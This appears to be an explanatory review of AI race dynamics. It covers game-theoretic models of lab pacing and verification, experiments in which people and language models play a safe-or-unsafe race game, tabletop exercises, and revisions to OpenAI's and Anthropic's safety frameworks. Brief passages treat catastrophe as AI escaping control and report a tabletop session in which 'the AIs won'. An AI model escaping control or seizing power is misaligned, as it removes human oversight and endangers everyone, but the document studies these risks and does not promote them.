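A leading lab and a lagging one may face different incentives. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that includes the gap between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. Raising the laggard's own estimate of how harmful a catastrophe would be ends that situation, but cutting its supply of chips does not. This result is troubling because followers at the frontier are three to ten months behind and may be less worried about catastrophe than the leaders.

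Even labs that all prefer a joint pause need some way to know that the others have paused. In a game with a single simultaneous choice, they have to guess. Abraham and colleagues stress methods for verifying a rival's restraint because, in every version of their game, a player that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

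## Models in which labs respond to one another over time

Labs watch each other's releases and can change their plans within weeks, so if one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may take its place. Economists have begun to model races that unfold over months or years, mostly in work from the second half of 2026. These models usually have only two players, and their inputs are as hard to measure as those of one-shot games, in which each lab chooses its speed once. But they can show whether expecting a rival to respond is enough to hold a lab back.

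### Pacing behind a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

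Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βA′). Progress therefore raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both move at speed g, they stay on the threshold, run no risk, and see their profits grow at rate g(α − β). Each unit of current profit is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race at full speed, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may cut them off. Let h be the effective hazard, meaning the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing rate does. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h), so joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

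h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the two firms give up by pacing.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm slows to g, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard only while it is still in front. When h is below the cutoff, the lost growth outweighs the avoided hazard, so the firm does better to race too.

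| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, in the middle region. Pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and racing 0.345, so both firms would be 16% better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.340 if the rival never stops racing, less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

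Faster safety progress helps prevent racing. If the hazard is constant, raising g from one half to three quarters halves both cutoffs, and a hazard of 0.9 then rules out permanent racing. Less obviously, fiercer rivalry (a larger β) also makes pacing easier to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity made teams reckless because cutting safety could put them ahead. In this model, a rival responds at once, so neither firm can expect to pull ahead, and a larger β only makes it less profitable for both to advance together.

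Firms that are already well above the threshold also race, even if pacing was possible earlier, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit and expose them to the hazard in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that pacing is no longer possible once the firms are only 0.06 above the threshold. Firms racing from the threshold get that far ahead of it in about 0.12 units of time, since the threshold is rising too. An agreement to pace the frontier may therefore work only if the labs make it early. Real labs would also have to agree on where the threshold is, which the firms in the model know exactly.

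### Hidden models and slow news

To account for hidden internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly races throughout a lag of length L builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead for as long as both firms race. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more tempting.

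With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, which are arbitrary and cannot be converted into months. When the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag because secret racing is too dangerous. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, they cannot sustain it however short the lag. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR.

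In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat stopping as permanent and assume that danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the hazard disappears when both firms stop. If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far two rivals will go, but it can be well past the point where a firm without a serious rival would stop. With one set of parameters, the lone firm would stop after running a 44% chance of disaster, while the two rivals would stop together after running a 78% chance.

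If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the limit can disappear. The firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the hazard until its rival finds out. When the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, and disaster is certain to strike eventually. Faster news rules out this equilibrium, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before giving up its own progress.

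Distrust makes this temptation worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop on a set date, because waiting for proof would take too long. At somewhat shorter delays, the firms prefer to wait for proof, so the agreement fails and both race to disaster. Stopping first and trusting a willing rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, while a large one would help.

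### Why information hurts in one model and helps in another

Letting teams see one another's capabilities mostly raised the risk of catastrophe in *Racing to the Precipice*, whereas seeing more mostly supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The results differ mainly because the information arrives at different times.

In the one-shot game, teams get any information about their rivals before their only decision, so no rival can respond to a cut in safety. In the newer models, a firm learns what its rival has done while there is still time to respond. Firms can therefore expect a rival to speed up when they do and to notice when they stop. If the deployment lag is long enough, most of the advantage of being able to respond disappears, and pacing fails unless the hazard is very high.

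The rewards differ too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading lab wins everything, however narrow its lead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a slightly better system earns slightly more profit. A small lead is also less decisive in the one-shot game by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which gave a similar result.

The models also differ in what labs can hide from one another. In the older model, teams choose how much safety to sacrifice, and their rivals see only capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only their speed, and the safety threshold rises whatever the firms do, so the paper's argument for transparency is an argument for making speed visible. A lab could keep to an agreed speed while secretly cutting its safety effort, and a rival watching its capabilities would not notice.

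Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is about timing, but it is closer to the one-shot games because the first deployment ends the race. Suppose deploying costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the loser gets nothing. A player choosing between leading and following will deploy once the prize is worth 20, because it would suffer a catastrophe whichever player deployed. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper limit to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20.

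A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes its deployment is ten percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than its rival's, a loss of 100 from catastrophe adds 10 to the value of going first, and a larger loss adds more. Several frontier labs have justified their speed in roughly this way. The argument depends on the rival deploying if the player waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, waiting can change what the rival does, so the danger no longer cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting.

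Tan also argues, without solving this case formally, that verification would reduce the pressure to rush early in a race but could set off a sprint at the end. A lab that can see its rivals are years from deployment can take its time. A lagging lab that can see a rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. This fits the comparison above, since labs near the finish have little time to respond to one another, which makes the race almost a one-shot game. Tan suggests pairing verification with an agreement to share the prize.

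### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster, in months, rivals would go than a coordinated industry in a detailed hypothetical scenario. Fudenberg and Koh do not give such a figure. Gan's model tracks progress month by month, but each lab commits at the start to devoting a constant share of its computing to capability research and cannot react later.

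The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over this period, computing power doubles every six months and research becomes ten times as productive. The hazard comes partly from using powerful systems and partly from training new ones. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

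Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means spending more months with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V. If V is 1%, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by slightly less than one percentage point when that probability is small.

How large must V be before a racing lab accepts the delay? Let there be N identical labs, each with an ongoing business worth B, competing for a prize Π that goes to the commercial leader. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this for every lab. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Now let one lab consider arriving a month later than planned:

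- The industry's cumulative hazard falls by V/N, because each lab's systems carry one Nth of the total.
- The lab loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its rewards come later.
- Its chance of the prize, 1/N when the labs are level, falls by κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of everything the lab expects to own, Π/N + B, this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

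The lab accepts the month if the first amount is at least as large as the other two combined. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule delays every lab's arrival by a month. No lab's odds change, and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard, so the hurdle is just r. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B, so π is 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four. The first three numerical columns of the table are percentages a month.

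| Labs | Discounting and shared hazard | Contest for the prize | Hurdle | Computing for research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, racing | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

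With three labs, the racing hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, and by then 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab used at the start. The common rule therefore still allows research, though it looks almost like a ban. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most a year gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% risk. The common rule maximizes only the labs' joint payoff and leaves out what everyone else would gain or lose from waiting.

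On the number of labs, Gan agrees with *Racing to the Precipice* and disagrees with Polborn, even though a losing lab can cause the catastrophe in both Gan's model and Polborn's. Part of the reason is that Gan's main version divides a given hazard among the labs, so each lab is responsible for less of it as their number grows. If each lab's systems instead carry a fixed hazard, the hurdle is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so beyond three, more rivals no longer make each lab hurry more. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because each new lab is another possible source of catastrophe.

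### What happens when one lab slows down

If one of three racing labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing spent on research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Milder restraint by one lab, with 10% of its computing spent on research, brings a similarly small share, 30%, of the reduction from a common rule at 10%.

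Rivals might not slow down at all when one lab does. Each of them becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But in a large field, an extra month of head start also improves its odds more. For a small slowdown among N level labs, the first effect outweighs the second only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's ongoing business. This always holds with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times the business with three labs and more than eight times with four. In Gan's baseline it is worth exactly three times, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one of the three labs. Rivals are therefore more likely to follow one lab's slowdown in a small field, which adds a condition to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result about credible commitments.

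### What goes into the numbers

Gan takes three inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18 months, the 75% for three racing labs and the number of companies. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research and 5% on safety, and that the prize makes up half the value of a three-lab industry. Gan sets the speed of safety learning by fitting the model to another judgement in the scenario, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%.

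Gan then chooses κ so that the best choice for three racing labs is half their computing. At that pace, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the other 7.5%. Gan thus derives κ from this remainder, without using market data. This κ implies that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5, which seems plausible but could be wrong by a lot. The results for a common rule, for other numbers of labs and for one lab's restraint all follow from these choices.

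If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the risk under a common rule is 3.8%, and the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The hurdle under racing falls to 1.7% a month, which is 6.9 times the hurdle under the common rule. The refitted κ is so small that a year's head start improves a lab's odds by only about 12%. Measuring how much being first is worth would therefore help test the model.

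The lower baseline also changes why labs race in the model. Each lab wants the prize and counts only its own share of the hazard. These motives reinforce each other, so the share of the gap attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. In the 75% case, the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap if removed first and 39% if removed second, an average of 65%. In the 25% case, the average is 44%. If catastrophe is less likely, making victory less valuable would therefore do less to slow the labs, and making each lab answer for the harm it risks to others would do relatively more.

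The model cannot be fitted for some inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research the best choice. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month spent near a dangerous system carries more risk, which makes delay less valuable. The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would push labs beyond 50%. Some surveys of AI researchers have medians below this threshold, at 5 to 10%, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If waiting brought no safety knowledge, labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

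The highest research shares in Gan's model deserve little weight. A lab that uses 95% of its computing for research and 5% for safety has none left to serve customers. Labs in the model can choose this split only because their payoffs exclude customer revenue.

### Safety effort, open publication and the White House accord

In Gan's model, requiring more safety effort reduces the risk of catastrophe, but by less than it would if labs did not speed up in response. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5%, racing labs raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, it would be 4%. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If safety knowledge builds up 25% faster, the risk falls to 66%, compared with 63% if the labs' speed did not change.

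Gan assesses the White House accord of September 2026 in the same way. The accord is a voluntary agreement by six AI and chip companies on safety controls and audits. It does not limit speed, so each lab's hurdle stays at 8.3% and the race continues as before. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, within the limits just described. The model does not include auditors, so it cannot show how well the accord's controls would work.

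Open publication has a much larger effect. Suppose every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, so that all labs work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, so each lab gives the two the same relative weight as a common rule does. The hurdle falls to r, and average research falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

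Real publication would fall short of this, because a delay of a few months gives the publishing lab a head start and research kept private gives labs a reason to race again. Gan also takes catastrophe to mean AI escaping control, so the model leaves out the possibility that published findings help someone build a weapon. Letting labs see but not copy a rival's progress would not have the same effect as publication, because a lab can still lose the race.

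### A rival outside the rule

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower that is not bound by the common rule, starts six months behind and keeps racing. If the domestic labs adopt the 0.06% research share, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. With safety effort unchanged, the best constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5%, which results in a global risk of 57%, compared with 80% if everyone races. Devoting 5% to research and 25% to safety lowers the risk to 41%.

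Some domestic rules increase global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk, for example, lowers the risk from domestic labs but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This happens because the ceiling slows those labs late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas, so open publication could also help it catch up.

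The alternative is for both sides to pause, which requires each to detect a secret restart in time to respond. This gets harder during the pause because both sides keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. Deterring a secret restart therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. Verified safety research by both sides during the pause would extend the agreement to 25.5 months.

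These dates depend on assumed payoffs, in which governments see less danger than the 75% scenario implies. If the payoffs reflect that scenario's risks, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret restart, so its threat to respond is not credible.

Agreements are even harder between close rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, a six-month lag gives only 4.4 months of warning, which is too little for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring but enough at half that cost. If the two are exactly equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so a pause can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. No agreement can start at the baseline cost if a six-month lead is enough to win, but an agreement can last about a year if winning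 takes a twelve-month lead.

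## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race game

Most formal models of AI races assume each lab makes the choice that serves it best. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, but researchers have run very few on AI races. In the most relevant one, researchers paid members of the public to play a race between two companies. A second team then had language models play the same game, and other groups run longer tabletop exercises.

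### Where the game comes from

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, introduced the game as a model of how behaviour spreads. Two teams race through a series of development rounds. A team that skips safety precautions saves money and moves s times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Simulated teams play race after race and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than calculate which is best. When the race is short and the prize is large, all the teams would earn more by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safe play only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, imitation leads the teams to race unsafely, and they all earn less than if they had all been safe. This range widens with more than two teams. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues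 (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less unsafe play when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

### The rules, and one short race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. To measure their appetite for risk, each participant first chose one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. After a comprehension test, the software paired participants at random. Each played a company competing with the other for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI.

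In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. They then see each other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. The rules are:

- Safe moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earn 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The average is nine rounds.
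- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
- The winner may then have a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players each run their own risk, and a loser runs none.

Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race ends after five rounds:

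| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.5, 2 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 4, 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so the chance of losing all the points is 3/5 × 60% = 36%, and A's expected payoff is 69.4. B keeps 6.6 points. If B had chosen Unsafe in round five, the race would have been a tie, with 58 points and a 36% risk for each player, and B's expected payoff would have been 37.1. Even if the maximum risk had been 90% instead of 60%, B's expected payoff would have been 26.7, about four times what B got by playing Safe.

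In a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. A player who always chooses Safe against an always-Unsafe rival is sure to lose and expects 5.4 points. If these were the only two strategies, the game would be a stag hunt at 60% and 90%, since each player would do best to match the other and both would prefer that they both choose Safe.

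But players can also choose Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move beats someone who always plays Safe, and it creates a risk of at most 10%, even in the 90% group. The maximum risk therefore discourages constant Unsafe play much more than it discourages an occasional Unsafe move.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and included 338 of them in the main analysis. They preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's choice of gamble to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

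Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Players' choices in the gambles did not predict Unsafe play either.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but the difference is hard to interpret because the three groups played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group was South African, against 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

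With the main predictions gone, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how each choice related to what had already happened in the race. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with each factor, to 2,888 decisions. These are the main results from the fullest version:

- **The rival's last move.** If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 65% of the time. This figure is for a player who is level in the race and has just played Safe.
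- **Position.** After a round in which both played Safe, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). The same player would choose Unsafe 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.
- **The first move.** People who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later. The coefficient is 0.217, just short of statistical significance.

The effect of position, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. It is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe play only among people who had just played Safe. Among those who had just played Unsafe, the coefficients imply that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

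The response to a rival's move is better supported, since it appears in every version of that regression that includes past moves. But in the different kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the coefficient for this response falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response may just reflect that some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout.

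These findings also deserve less trust than a successful preregistered prediction, for two general reasons. Researchers who choose their analyses after seeing the data can try many, and a few will look significant by chance. The moves also weren't assigned at random. A player's rival may have chosen Unsafe because the player did so two rounds earlier. Players who prefer Unsafe also get ahead by choosing it, so a difference between leaders and followers may reflect that preference rather than their position in the race. An experiment could avoid this confounding by pairing people with a computer that moves at random, or by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

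Even so, people probably don't ignore their rivals completely. Players in other repeated games often copy their opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win.

### What this race leaves out

In this experiment, the risk falls only on the player who takes it, and only if that player wins or ties. A player who loses to a reckless rival loses only the prize. A catastrophe from advanced AI would hurt the cautious labs too, and the theoretical results depend heavily on that shared harm. If Unsafe moves had endangered others, players might have been more careful, or they might have given up on caution because a rival could ruin them anyway. The experiment can't show which.

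The experiment also kept the competition the same in every race, with two players and a fixed prize. It therefore cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to having a rival, or whether four labs would be more reckless than two. The players were individuals with a couple of pounds at stake for about 20 minutes' work, while a lab has a board, lawyers and a safety team.

### Language models in the same game

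Varying the number of players costs much less when the players are AI models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the two-player game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three small Gemini models. People were in the middle, at 56%.

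The models played differently in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did. But the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was of little use in predicting what the model did next. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every turn when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This approach also earns the players the most if both must follow the same fixed policy. GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe at every level of risk.

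People also played in more varied ways than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their pattern of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. Simulated labs that all run on one model could therefore behave much more alike than real decision-makers would.

Only the two GPT nano models played races with three, four or five companies. There were 180 of these races, and the models chose Unsafe at these rates:

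| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players grew. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are much higher than its 54% in two-player races, but Pham and colleagues did not run matching two-player races, so the third player may not have caused the difference.

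Adding players also changed the incentives. In each round, the companies split 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company has 1 point deducted. If every company is Safe, each therefore gains 1 point per round in a two-company game but loses 0.2 in a five-company game. Five tied companies also get only 20 points each from the prize, compared with 50 each for two, so a company has more to gain by breaking away. A cleaner test would change the number of players while holding these incentives fixed, although a new competitor in a real market usually changes them too.

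In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which resembles the human result on falling behind. GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on its position. Adding a description of the company's executive to the prompt had a far larger effect. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one. GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed under the bolder descriptions, with leaders choosing Unsafe more often than followers, probably because they had taken the lead by choosing Unsafe.

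It is also unclear how well the models could follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the points for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. Changing the story around the game while keeping the rules identical changed its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Larger models may well keep track better, but the study did not give the seven main players this test. A model can make a series of sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is ahead, so its choices are poor evidence about what a company would do.

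### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises are less controlled and have smaller samples than experiments in which players choose between Safe and Unsafe, but they represent a richer situation. Players take the roles of governments and companies, negotiate with one another, and respond to a wider range of events. Intelligence Rising, one of the best-known AI exercises, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University who helped create the game, said that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked.

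Facilitators who have run the game dozens of times report that races between the teams were often destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. This fits the formal models in which restraint is possible but fragile. However, the facilitators both ran the sessions and judged what recurred in them, so their expectations could have influenced how the games went as well as what they reported.

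The scenario can also steer players towards a particular kind of answer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants learned of a huge Chinese AI programme while an American company was asking the US government for support. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. The company's request had already raised the question of how to help it, which may partly explain why these responses look like racing. The participants also had to judge whether the technical claims about both programmes were true, whereas players in the online experiment could see their rival's exact position.

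Two sessions of an exercise by the AI Futures Project show how much the outcome can depend on who is given which role. In one, the scenario assumed a competent US government that was very worried about catastrophe. That government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and very worried government, but it had much less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won easily.

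## How labs' safety rules and release decisions have responded to rivals

The labs' own record is more direct evidence than experiments in which volunteers or chatbots play a race game. Part of that record is in the safety frameworks that most frontier labs publish. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the safeguards the lab plans to have ready for each. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with one. Some governments now require such documents, but each lab still writes its own and can revise it. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow the lab to consider rivals' safeguards when setting its own.

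### OpenAI's exception for marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a threat with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It promises to have strong enough safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

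A section on marginal risk allows an exception. If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
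- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception the day after OpenAI published it. The reasoning behind the exception is sound for some dangers but not for loss of control. As in Polborn's model, one lab's strict safeguards do little to prevent a bioweapon attack once a capable model with weaker safeguards is public. But the risk that a rival's system might escape doesn't make OpenAI's system any less likely to escape, so a second poorly guarded system adds to the danger. OpenAI's exception covers every category it tracks, including AI that speeds up AI research.

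The conditions leave labs a lot of room to loosen their safeguards. A lab can easily stay more protective than a developer that has hardly any safeguards, and users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, but each lab would apply it separately. If the yearly risk of severe harm were already 10% and five labs each added 0.4 percentage points by loosening their safeguards, the total would rise to 12%, even though each lab could call its own contribution too small to matter.

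When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about how well those companies guard them. This seems to let the group accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using the exception, which requires public acknowledgement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

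Anthropic's 2023 policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If a model was going to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

The pledge had an escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause broadened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

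Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to apply regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. Its existing protections against biological misuse stayed in the first group, while security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation.

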